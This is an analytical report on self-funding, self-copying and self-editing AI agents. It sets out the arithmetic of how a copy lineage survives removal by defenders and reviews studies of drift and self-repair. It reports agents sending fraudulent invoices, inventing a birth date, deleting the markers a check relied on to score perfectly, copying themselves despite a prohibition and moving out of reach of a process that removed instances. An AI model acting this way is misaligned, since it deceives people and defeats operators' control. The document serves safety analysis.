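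The losses leave out the cost of running the models, which could be the largest expense. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them running for 72 hours. They earned nothing and used about $2,800 of inference in total, or $133 per agent per day. That is more than five times the $24 in the earlier calculation, even though almost all the agents were idle most of the time. Fable's businesses averaged about $44 a day in sales, so a model bill of that size would have been about three times their revenue.

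Longer experiments have also lost money. In April 2026, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a Stockholm café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was the normal cost of opening a café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. A member of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's context, so Mona no longer had a record of them. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports little improvement by November. On most days the café made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

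Agents do much better in simulations. The trade publication Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated contest between vending-machine operators with an average balance of $11,182, although it broke 11 agreements with its rivals. But the simulation software supplies customers, which the real businesses had trouble finding.

There is less evidence about trading. Qu and colleagues cite several studies of agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency, but report no profits after costs. They also describe earlier agents that held their own wallets, such as Truth Terminal, a social-media chatbot that the BBC called a crypto millionaire. Most of these projects depended on issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value comes largely from online attention. A change in one platform's policy could end that income. We also can't infer from a few spectacular successes how a typical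 agent would do.

Identity checks were an obstacle even for agents that already had bank accounts. In Andon Labs' experiment, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up and completed tasks that the other two handed to a person. An agent with no human to ask would have to do without such services or lie to get them, so being honest limits how self-sovereign an agent can be in practice.

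### Is self-funding too difficult?

Qu and colleagues accept that agents can't yet support themselves reliably. But they argue that an agent could survive on one narrow kind of work or on occasional profitable periods, and that falling costs will make more kinds of work profitable. They conclude that economic difficulty may delay self-funding agents but can't rule them out.

The point about narrow work is sound, because fifteen failures in 77 hours don't show that no profitable niche exists. An agent that found one could copy itself to exploit it. But if the search took 99 failures before one success, it would cost about $18,000 at the average loss of $183 per business. An agent with only its own earnings couldn't afford that, but a developer who hoped to share in the profits might pay for it.

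An agent that earns money only occasionally could shut down to save money, but it couldn't restart itself. It would have to pay in advance for a service to restart it, and keep enough in reserve to run until its next sale.

The argument from falling costs is the weakest part of the reply, because costs fall for everyone. If an agent can write a report for a dollar, so can an agent with a human sponsor, and the sponsored agent can easily open accounts. Competition would push the report's price down towards its cost. Qu and colleagues expect agents to depress freelancers' pay, but the same pressure would reduce what a self-sovereign agent could earn. Better models help an agent make a profit only while it offers something customers can't get almost as cheaply elsewhere.

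Fraud could let an agent cover its costs sooner than honest work would. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked them. It then sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it hadn't done. The company cancelled the invoices immediately, but if recipients had paid 4% of the total, that would have more than covered an average agent's expenses for the whole experiment. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find illegal activity more profitable, even if its developer never intended it.

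Their reply therefore refutes the claim that self-funding is impossible, but it gives little reason to think self-funding is near. The best evidence that it is near is the jump in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. However, none of the 2026 business experiments described here made a profit, and in Andon Labs' case that was true even before counting the cost of the model.

### The survival condition

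An agent that earns a surplus can spend it on copies. Qu and colleagues say a lineage can persist when new copies start faster than existing ones are removed.

Suppose each copy starts 0.5 new copies a day on average, and providers and defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day. A copy then lasts about 3.3 days on average. The expected number of copies grows by 0.2 per copy per day, so it doubles about every 3.5 days. Starting from one copy, the expected number after 30 days is about 400.

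Yet a lineage that begins with one copy will probably die out. The first thing that happens to that copy is either its removal or the start of a second copy. Removal comes first with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. Otherwise there are two copies, and the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both do. If q is the probability that a single copy's line dies out, then:

q = 0.375 + 0.625q²

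The solution is q = 0.6, the removal rate divided by the copying rate. The equation's other solution, q = 1, applies when removal is at least as fast as copying. The average of 400 therefore combines a 60% chance of no copies with a 40% chance of about 1,000. A lineage that begins with five copies dies out only if all five lines fail, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 0.08.

So a lineage that satisfies the survival condition can last, but it may still die out. Defenders have their best chance of eliminating it while there are only a few copies. To be sure of eventually eliminating a lineage of any size, they would have to raise the removal rate to 0.5, which means cutting a copy's average life from 3.3 days to two.

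The lineage's finances also limit how fast it can copy. If each copy saved a surplus of $4.60 a day, it could start 0.5 new copies a day only if each new one cost about $9 or less. If a new copy cost more than about $15, copying would be slower than the 0.3 removals a day and the lineage would die out. Stolen money or computing power would remove this limit.

These calculations assume that each removal is independent of the others, which is reasonable if different hosting companies discover copies one at a time. The assumption fails if all the copies use the same model provider, cloud account or wallet, because a single decision can then stop them all. If a provider on which every copy depends has a 1% chance each day of permanently cutting them off, the lineage has at most a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, whether it has five copies or 5,000.

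Such a cut-off has already happened to a leading model, though the target wasn't a self-copying agent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that testers had finished only 218 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects with Fable 5 when the US government restricted access to it. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) also mentions that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. If a lineage had relied on one of those models, all its copies would have lost access at the same time.

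Qu and colleagues reply that centralised control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't prevent them, because a lineage can spread across providers and countries. The arithmetic supports this if the providers act separately. If half the copies use one provider and half use another, losing one provider sets the lineage back by one doubling, or about 3.5 days. Copies that run their own open-weight model don't need a model provider, but they need more expensive machines. Spreading out also costs money, because the agent must open an account with each extra provider and keep it in credit, using the same few dollars a day that pay for new copies.

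## How memory and self-editing weaken safety constraints

An agent that runs for months can change as it writes memories, edits its identity files, builds tools and, in some designs, rewrites its own code or retrains its own model. Each change may make sense at the time, yet together they can produce behaviour that no one would have approved. Researchers call this gradual change drift, and it can happen without an attacker or an agent that wants to escape its rules.

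### How reasonable updates add up

The simplest form of drift comes from memory. An agent records what it did and how well it went. When a similar task comes up, the harness puts that record back into the model's context, which makes the agent more likely to act the same way again. The agent then records the new outcome too, and after enough repetitions it has a habit that nobody wrote into its instructions.

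In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds of conversation and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The harm came from the rule the agent drew from that one refund, which a manager who saw nothing else might have let pass as good service.

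*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) states that "contamination needs no adversary," so a defence that looks only for attackers will miss errors that arise without one. Asking the agent to check a doubtful memory against its other memories may not help either. Suppose twelve entries favour refunds and one policy note forbids them. If the agent wrote eleven of the twelve after reading the first, those eleven add almost no evidence, but the twelve still look like a large majority. The same paper cites earlier work in which the best models noticed only about 55% of the time that a memory was no longer valid.

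Drift can also escape notice because each step is small. Suppose every update reduces the share of harmful requests an agent refuses by 2%, and a reviewer tests the agent on 100 such requests before and after each update. A fall from 99 refusals to 97 looks like chance, so the reviewer approves the update. After 20 updates, the agent refuses only about 66%. A reviewer who compared each version with the original would catch the change much sooner. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, calls this accumulation "compositional drift" and considers it a more important danger in self-modifying agents than a sudden turn to bad behaviour.

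### What can change, and who can see or undo it

How easily someone can catch and reverse drift depends on which part of the agent has changed.

| Part | How visible a change is | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity files | High: a reviewer can compare two versions line by line | The owner can restore the old text in moments, but what the agent stored under the new text remains |
| Persistent memory | Medium: a reviewer can read the entries but can't tell how strongly they will affect later decisions | Entries are easy to delete; summaries and later entries based on them remain |
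| Tools | Medium: the code is readable, but a flaw may matter only in some uses | A tool is easy to remove; other tools may have inherited its flaw |
| Harness code | High if the system logs every edit, though a harmful edit can look like tidying | Easy if an earlier version exists and still works under current conditions |
| Weights | Very low: a change shows only in behaviour | Complete if someone saved a checkpoint; further training may repair only part of the damage |

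Changes leave traces in other places, so the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) includes summaries, search indices, skills, permissions and cached plans among the things a rollback must cover.

Tallam divides an agent into five layers. The developer sets two before deployment. Pretraining gives the model its general abilities, and post-training alignment shapes what it refuses and how it behaves by default. The other three, which can change during use, are self-narrative (the identity files), memory, and changes to the weights. Tools and harness code have no layer of their own, although changes to either can weaken safety.

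For each layer, Tallam estimates how hard it is to oversee, using four quantities between 0 and 1. Mutation rate is how often the layer changes, and downstream coupling is how strongly a change affects later behaviour. Observability and reversibility are how easily people can see a change and undo it. The formula is:

governance load = mutation rate × downstream coupling × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

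The 0.05 keeps the result from becoming enormous when observability is close to zero.

| Layer | Mutation rate | Downstream coupling | Reversibility | Observability | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
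| Weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory's load is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. Identity files change more often than anything else, but their load is about 25 times lower because people can easily read and restore them.

Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them, so the exact scores mean little. The order of the layers also depends on the agent. An agent that calls a hosted model can't change its weights, so its weight-change load is zero and memory becomes the hardest layer to oversee. If its operator could raise the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.90, memory's load would fall from 0.61 to about 0.09. The formula is therefore most useful for finding where better records or backups would help most.

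### An experiment in undoing a change

Tallam also tested whether restoring an identity file restores behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original file contained instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, and an edited version contained instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. While using the edited file, the agent received messages from users who wanted speed. One user asked it to remember that momentum mattered more to the team than a complete first answer. The agent decided which exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original file but left the memory unchanged.

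A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the agent's advice on five ambiguous business problems, such as whether to release an urgent software fix after only basic testing. One score, from 1 to 7, measured how strongly the answers showed the edited style. The original agent scored 2.0, and the agent with the edited file and the memory scored 7.0. After Tallam restored the original file, the score was 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was therefore:

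(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The judge also scored how well the answers matched the agent's current identity file. That score fell from 7.0 to 3.6 after the restoration, so anyone who read the restored file would have misjudged how the agent would behave.

The experiment used only five tasks and one small model, with a language model as the judge. The result also varies with the measure. By the same calculation, about 65% of the increase in the agent's bias towards action survived, compared with 94% of its loss of thoroughness.

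A more serious weakness is that Tallam didn't give the same user messages to an agent that had kept the original file throughout. The users had asked for speed, so an agent that remembers this and stays brief is partly doing what they wanted. The experiment therefore shows that memory can outweigh a restored identity file, but it doesn't show that the edited file caused the agent to form those memories. The change also wasn't permanent, because the model's weights never changed. Restoring the file and deleting the memory would have returned the agent to its starting condition, though this would also have erased everything it had learned.

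The result still shows that denying an agent write access to its persona file is an incomplete precaution, because the agent's memory can make its behaviour diverge from what the file describes.

### How much safety agents lost in tests

Tallam measured a change in style, while Shao and colleagues measured safety in agents that changed through their memory, weights, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps that the harness puts the model through). They also tried simple fixes, mostly adding a sentence or two to the prompt.

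| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe responses from a 7-billion-parameter model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Later tasks with an unsafe outcome | Not measured | 65.5% | Not tested |
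| Tools from the internet | Projects with hidden malicious code refused | Not measured | 7.3% (best model) | 69.0% |

Memories of ordinary work can weaken an agent's safety constraints. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, spent three rounds repairing software and drew strategies from the experience. With those strategies in its context, it refused barely half of the harmful requests it was given, down from almost all. The share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This increase was smaller than the fall in refusals because in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

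In a second memory test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback and a new situation in which it would harm someone. In one case, a medical agent whose earlier patients had liked reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven leading models of 2025, the average rate of unsafe answers was 71.8%, compared with zero without memory. A note saying that the memories were only for reference reduced the rate to 51.4%. The test measured how easily a misleading history sways a model, but not how often an agent would build up such a history on its own.

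Simple probability can explain much of the workflow result. An automatic optimiser had changed the workflow from one attempt at each coding task to three, followed by a step that picked the best. That step tended to pick detailed answers, even when the detail was harmful. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always picked an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals. The chance of that is 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts by the same model aren't independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a harmless-looking edit can remove most of an agent's refusals without making the model less likely to refuse on any single attempt.

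Shao and colleagues tested how agents reuse their own tools by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. The first task led the agent to write a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse that tool where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In nearly half of those cases the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so a reviewer who inspected only the tools would have missed the problem. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

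*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) studies agents that distil reusable skills from their work and can see the old skills when they write new ones. An agent can carry the reasoning of a flawed skill into later ones, so deleting the original leaves the skills derived from it in place. Two skills that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, and a reviewer who tests them one at a time won't discover this.

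When models trained on tasks they had set for themselves, their weights changed, and safety declined in every model that Shao and colleagues tested, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the service agent's sudden collapse. A computer-use agent that had refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites no longer did either after training itself. Extra safety training recovered only about three percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model, not enough to return it to its starting level.

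Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages don't describe current agents. The refusal tests also measure how agents respond to harmful requests, not whether they cause harm unprompted. But the way the losses arose is likely to carry over. In each case the agent was improving at its work, and nothing in the process rewarded it for staying safe.

### Self-improving agents and the tests that select them

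Even if safety counts towards its score, an agent that can edit its own code may find a way to raise the score without becoming safer. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that improves coding agents by repeatedly taking one from an archive, having it edit its own code, testing the new version on programming problems and adding it to the archive if it works. The underlying model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%, and the researchers found no harmful behaviour.

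The researchers then gave the system a safety problem to fix. The model sometimes wrote out imaginary tool calls and results, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the harness added special markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points by avoiding such imitations and using its tools properly. One agent learned to detect and remove many of the imaginary calls, and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, which left the check unable to detect imaginary calls even though the model could still invent results.

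The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the checking functions from them. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see those functions. A comment in the edited code described the change as a switch to a structured format, so it looked like routine tidying. Nothing shows that the agent meant to deceive, and the result doesn't depend on its intentions, because a process that selects agents by score will favor the one that disabled the check over the one that partly solved the problem.

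In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended this system so that agents could also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. The agents built a performance tracker and a persistent memory, neither of which the researchers had designed. The researchers then applied the improved procedure to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it raised accuracy from zero to about 62%, while the original procedure produced almost no improvement. Part of the gain came from learning the required answer format, but the experiment shows that changes to how an agent improves itself can carry over to tasks where nobody has tested them.

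*Hyperagents* warns that agents that rewrite themselves could change faster than people can audit them, and that present safeguards may become harder to apply as the agents grow more capable. In the experiments, the agents ran in isolated containers without general internet access, and the researchers logged every edit. The agents never saw the final test problems, so they couldn't tailor their code to them. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests don't stop agents from gaming the scores used during training.

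In the main experiments, the agents also couldn't edit the code that scored and selected them. This restriction is sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the earlier cheating, because the agent that scored 2.0 changed the records that the scoring code relied on, not the code itself. Those records need protection too.

An edit that legitimately passes every test can still become unsafe later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models optimise small programs that check permissions before acting. The original program looked up the current permission on every request, while an optimised version stored the answer and checked again only when the user's access token changed. This was correct under the existing rules. The researchers then added a rule that let someone further up the chain withdraw permission without changing the token, and the optimised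 program kept acting on permission that had been withdrawn.

After the rule change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe. Those optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and block permitted work, while those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did the original program. In another experiment, the selection process kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs because it used scores from before the rule change, although a correct program was in the archive every time.

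### Could an agent lose the ability to learn from correction?

In all these cases, someone who noticed the problem could still try to correct the agent. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) argues that unrestricted self-editing could make correction ineffective. It describes a "utility-learning tension", in which an agent accepts edits that improve its results now but can destroy the conditions it needs to learn later.

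The simplest example is a program that sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 different numbers. Suppose the program raises the degree whenever this improves its results on the examples it has. By degree 99, it can fit any labels on 100 different numbers, even random ones. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the program will classify the next number correctly, even though each increase in degree improved its results on the examples it had.

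The general result uses the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues treat all the rules that an agent could reach through its own edits as one family. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if this family's VC dimension is finite. Keeping each version of the agent simple isn't enough, because the family can still have an infinite VC dimension.

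*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, applies this to safety. Suppose a supervisor shows an agent 20 requests that it should have refused. An agent with limited flexibility can fit them only by changing its general rule. A much more flexible agent could treat them as 20 exceptions. It would then pass a retest on those requests but respond to the next harmful one as it would have before. An agent might also reach this state by giving less weight to corrections when it updates itself, or by rejecting edits that would make it easier to correct. None of this requires the agent to be hostile to correction.

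The mathematical results depend on the strong assumptions that examples come independently from an unchanging source, that the agent edits one part of itself at a time, and that it makes an edit only after formally proving that the edit increases its immediate utility. To prove that an agent will destroy its ability to learn, Wang and colleagues also assume that there is always a more complex version that fits the evidence at least as well, and that the agent values complexity for its own sake.

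No current agent fits this description. A language-model agent doesn't prove anything before it edits its notes, and its tasks change from week to week. The theorem also concerns a guarantee that covers every possible source of data. An agent can lose that guarantee and still learn well from the data it encounters, as large neural networks regularly do. Real computers have finite memory, so the practical question is whether an agent's flexibility grows much faster than its supply of corrections.

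The experimental support for the theorem is weak so far. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to a fixed limit and then let a second version continue past it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same set of corrections then improved the first version by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. The 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the reported spread of more than 0.3 points around each figure. The classifier's range of possible rules also stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test the growth in flexibility that the theorem is about.

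Wang and colleagues propose that every edit pass two gates. It must improve results on separate data by a set margin and keep the agent within a complexity limit chosen in advance. The margin also limits how many edits the agent can make. If its error rate starts at 30%, the best achievable rate is 10%, and every edit must bring a real improvement of at least two percentage points, it can make at most ten. But the guarantee holds only if the agent can't weaken the gates, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem.

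### Evidence that self-editing can leave safety intact

There is also a theoretical argument that a well-designed agent would leave its goals alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent won't modify itself if it accounts for the effects of doing so and judges the future by its current goals. For example, an agent that values careful advice would expect to give worse advice if it came to value only speed, so it would have no reason to make that change.

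The proof assumes that the agent knows what its changes will do. The service agent showed no sign of foreseeing how storing a successful refund would affect its later behaviour. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outside process chose which versions to keep, so an agent's attachment to its own goals would have done little to protect them. The theorem gives reason to doubt that capable agents will deliberately abandon their goals, but drift mostly happens without such a decision.

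A more practical defence is the model's training. Tallam stresses the dangers of editable layers but accepts that post-training alignment often outweighs shallow edits to an agent's text, which is why telling an agent to ignore its safety rules doesn't usually work. The measurements partly support this. After its memory had changed, the coding agent still refused more than half of the harmful requests, and nearly 80% of all the harmful requests failed. But in Tallam's own experiment, editing the identity file was enough to move the style score from 2.0 to 7.0. Training may protect a refusal to cause harm better than it protects a cautious tone. Even so, the refusals weakened considerably in Shao and colleagues' test, and an agent that retrains its own model can change the trained disposition itself.

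Self-editing can also make an agent safer. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that scored 1.67 did reduce imaginary tool calls, with the same freedom to edit itself as the version that cheated. In *Hyperagents*, one agent recorded in its self-made memory that a recent change had made its paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and it corrected the reviewer's instructions in the next version. This was a performance error, but an agent could track safety scores the same way if someone supplied reliable ones.

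The strongest evidence on this side comes from the experiment with permission checks. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues required every program to pass the current tests before it could run, none of the 72 runs ended with an unsafe program on the main tests, compared with 22 when the selection process relied on old scores. On a separate set of tests, at most two did. In their main study, agents checked this way finished with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the checks. So these agents could keep most of the benefit of self-editing without giving up safety. This would often be harder on other tasks, because a program can determine exactly whether an action had permission, but no comparable test can settle whether a refund was too generous or advice too hasty.

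## Self-repair, and where the capabilities conflict

One remedy for drift is to return an agent to an earlier state. An owner can do this by hand, but some agents can do it themselves. Every repair requires deciding which state counts as healthy. If the state an agent tries to restore differs from the one its owner wants, the agent will treat some of the owner's changes as damage and undo them.

### The repair loop

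Self-repair has four steps. The agent, or the software around it, detects that something has changed, compares the current state with a target, restores whatever is missing or wrong, and verifies that the restoration worked. The Kubernetes operator described earlier repeats these steps, using a target that a developer wrote in advance.

Xie built the loop into Dalek, an experimental agent system from September 2026. Dalek keeps a description of the parts it should have, and a separate history of its messages and every part it has installed or removed. Xie defines self-maintenance as restoring a target through the machine's own construction process. The target must exist before the repair begins, and can be the list of parts, the job one part should do, or a general ability such as making copies.

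To test the repair of missing parts, Xie stopped the machine, deleted the stored record of one group of parts, and restarted it. The machine started without the group, compared itself with its description, and rebuilt the group with the same text and connections. The rebuilt group lacked its earlier history because the description covers only what to build. This repair needed no language model, and a scripted stand-in took the model's place.

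Another experiment used three machines that regularly checked on one another. When Xie killed one, a neighbour detected that it was down but failed to restart it. The language model that wrote the checking program had put the restart command in the wrong format. Dalek discarded the command without an error message, and nothing checked whether the restart had worked. Xie found the mistake and sent the neighbour a diagnosis and the old code. The neighbour's model wrote a corrected version in about 70 seconds, and the neighbour then restarted the stopped machine, which rebuilt itself from its stored history.

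Xie also removed the part that directs copying. A model given only a written specification produced a replacement within a four-minute run. The machine used it to make a copy, and the copy made another. The replacement differed from the original and handled some cases the original had missed, so the machine had modified itself while repairing itself. The model had no permission to install parts or to start and stop machines, but the part it wrote requested these permissions, and the machine granted them. An owner who allows repairs but wants to approve new permissions would have to watch for repairs that add them.

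Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once, so the results show that such repairs are possible but not how often they succeed. In every case, the decisions about what to repair and what counted as success came from outside the machine. A person built the first machine in the line, and people supplied the diagnosis and the specification. Xie says that Dalek doesn't choose its own targets.

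Repair can also become impossible. To repair itself, Dalek needs a working part to receive construction requests, a model or person to write replacements, and a surviving description or specification. It also has to be running. If it stops, the host computer, a person or another machine has to start it. Other copies can provide this help or continue the work. Guan and colleagues attribute their worm's resilience to its lack of a single point of failure.

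### When the agent decides what to restore

Xie suggests, as future work, that a machine could hold its own specifications, which its parts could propose, test and adopt. The machine could then recognise two differently written parts as equally good and pass its specifications on to its copies. But an agent that can edit its own specifications can make any state count as healthy.

Suppose the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds had saved its state every night and used the latest save as its repair target. Once it had formed the habit of granting them, the target would contain the habit. If a manager then deleted the memories behind the habit, the next repair would restore them. If the agent had kept its original state as the target, a repair would have removed the habit, but also a new refund policy that the manager had approved. The agent's state doesn't show which changes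 someone approved, so a safe target needs a record of approvals that the agent can't edit.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had agents run a service on a Kubernetes cluster and told them to keep its queue and response time healthy, leaving them to decide how. The instructions didn't mention copying, but starting more instances was an ordinary way to handle the load, and the agents had the access to do it. Each model had ten trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service every time without exceeding the three instances it needed. Qwen2.5-72B also succeeded every time but always started more than three. For hosted models such as Claude, starting more instances was closer to file replication.

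The laboratory counts this as self-replication, but it resembles a web shop renting extra servers during a sale. The trials with conflicting instructions are more informative about safety. In these, the laboratory told four models to restore the service without consuming or interfering with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in nine trials to two. Qwen3-32B still copied itself in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. A prohibition in the prompt therefore did not reliably prevent copying when it conflicted with the assigned goal.

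The laboratory then added a threat that the agent would be shut down and replaced if it failed. For o4-mini, the number of trials with copying rose from two to three out of ten, which could easily be chance. The other three models' copying rates didn't change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless summarises the July results as showing that such threats can restore the intent to replicate despite prohibitions.

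### Copying to survive repeated termination

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, from February 2026, adds a harder scenario. An automatic process kept reducing the number of running instances to free resources. The prompt made continuous availability the agent's "primary mission" and included an instruction to take appropriate measures if the number fell. Kubernetes managed the identical instances together as a group, called a deployment. Adding instances to this deployment helped only briefly because the process removed them. To complete the task, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process could not affect.

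| Model | Started at least one new instance | Created a separate deployment | Went beyond three instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 10% | 70% |
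| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The other 12 model variants never created a separate deployment either. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with ten trials per model, so the ranking near the top means little. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their low success rates are a poor guide to what current agents could do.

Many of the failures came from poor verification. Qwen2.5-72B kept raising the original deployment back to nine instances each time the number fell, without trying another method. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement but then checked the original deployment instead. Because the original was still shrinking, the model treated the repair as a failure and created another, unnecessary copy.

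Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence that survival threats "fundamentally alter model behavior", and note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recovery rate rose from 0% to 70%. The 0% rate matches the July trials that banned the use of cluster resources. The new prompt contained no such ban, and the same model had recovered the service in every July trial without one. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the threat from that of lifting the ban. The experiment also doesn't show that the models valued their own survival, since the prompt told them to keep the service available.

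It shows that an agent can defeat a legitimate control while carrying out a legitimate instruction. The process that removed instances represented a decision by whoever managed the cluster, and the agents that succeeded carried out their instruction by moving where that process could not remove them.

### When repair undoes a correction

Dalek's rebuilding experiment would have had the same result if Xie had deleted the group of parts because it was dangerous. The machine compared the parts it had with those listed in its description, regardless of why they differed. Similarly, if an operator deletes the file for a harmful tool in an agent, the tool could return at the next restart.

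Dalek also has an official way to remove a part. An operator sends a request to the machine's constructor, which retires the part and reports the removal to the registry that holds the description. The next repair then leaves the part out. A lasting correction has to change the target as well as the running agent, and an ordinary agent's target may exist in several places. An owner who adds a spending limit to an agent's identity file would also have to add it to the nightly backup, the template that starts new instances, and any copy that might restore this one.

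The official route relies on the constructor, so a faulty constructor can block it. If the constructor stops working and has no successor, it can't be replaced this way, because it is the component that installs parts. An operator then has to act from outside by stopping the machine or deleting its files, and the repair process is likely to treat either action as damage. An emergency stop would therefore have to switch off repair as well as the agent.

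### When repair restores the fault

A repair makes a machine match its description, so an error in the description becomes an error in the machine. Xie acknowledges that in Dalek, a part with permission to change the machine can install one thing and register another, which makes the description wrong. Xie regards such errors as mutations that will disappear if they leave descendants unable to function. Errors that stop a machine from running or copying itself will disappear this way, but a missing safety check does neither, and may even let the machine copy itself faster.

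Faults can also survive in unfinished work. Suppose processing a message crashes Dalek's software. After a restart, the message is still pending, so the machine delivers it again and the software crashes again. Xie calls this a poison message. If a neighbouring copy wakes the machine, the cycle only repeats. Someone has to identify the message and set it aside, and Dalek has no built-in way to do this.

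How well ordinary backups work depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. If an agent saves its state every night, keeps the last seven saves, and picks up a bad memory two weeks before anyone notices, every backup contains it. If the agent keeps 30, a clean backup exists, but restoring it removes two weeks of useful notes and authorised changes along with the fault. The owner can add these back but has to check each one, because the bad memory may have influenced it.

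Checking a restored agent against the checkpoint it came from won't reveal that the checkpoint was corrupted, because the two will match. To find the fault, a reviewer needs an independent standard, such as a set of requests that the agent ought to refuse.

### Copies, memories and money

Copies that start out identical become different. Xie defines an individual machine as its description and its history. A copy in Dalek inherits the description but begins with an empty history, so the two machines differ from the first entry. In a system that also copies memory, the copies differ once they have different experiences. If a client tells one copy to stop sending emails, the other will keep sending them unless somebody passes on the request.

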